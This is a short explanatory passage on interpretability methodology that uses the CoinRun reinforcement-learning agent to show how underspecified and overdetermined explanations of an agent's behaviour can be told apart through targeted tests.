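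*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, where the observations are too limited to tell the explanations apart, as when the coin is always at the right-hand end. The other is overdetermination, where the system contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior alone, so there is no single correct explanation. Limiting the complexity of explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination requires more targeted interventions, such as changing two concepts together.

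Each new test rules out some explanations and leaves others. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent doesn't seek the coin, and making the wall permeable showed that it doesn't seek the wall. But every level starts at the left, so "the agent moves right" and "the agent moves away from its starting point" both still fit. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, having it move a short way left, and then watching which way it goes would help distinguish them. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the agent heads for the far end of the level and doesn't aim for the coin or the wall.
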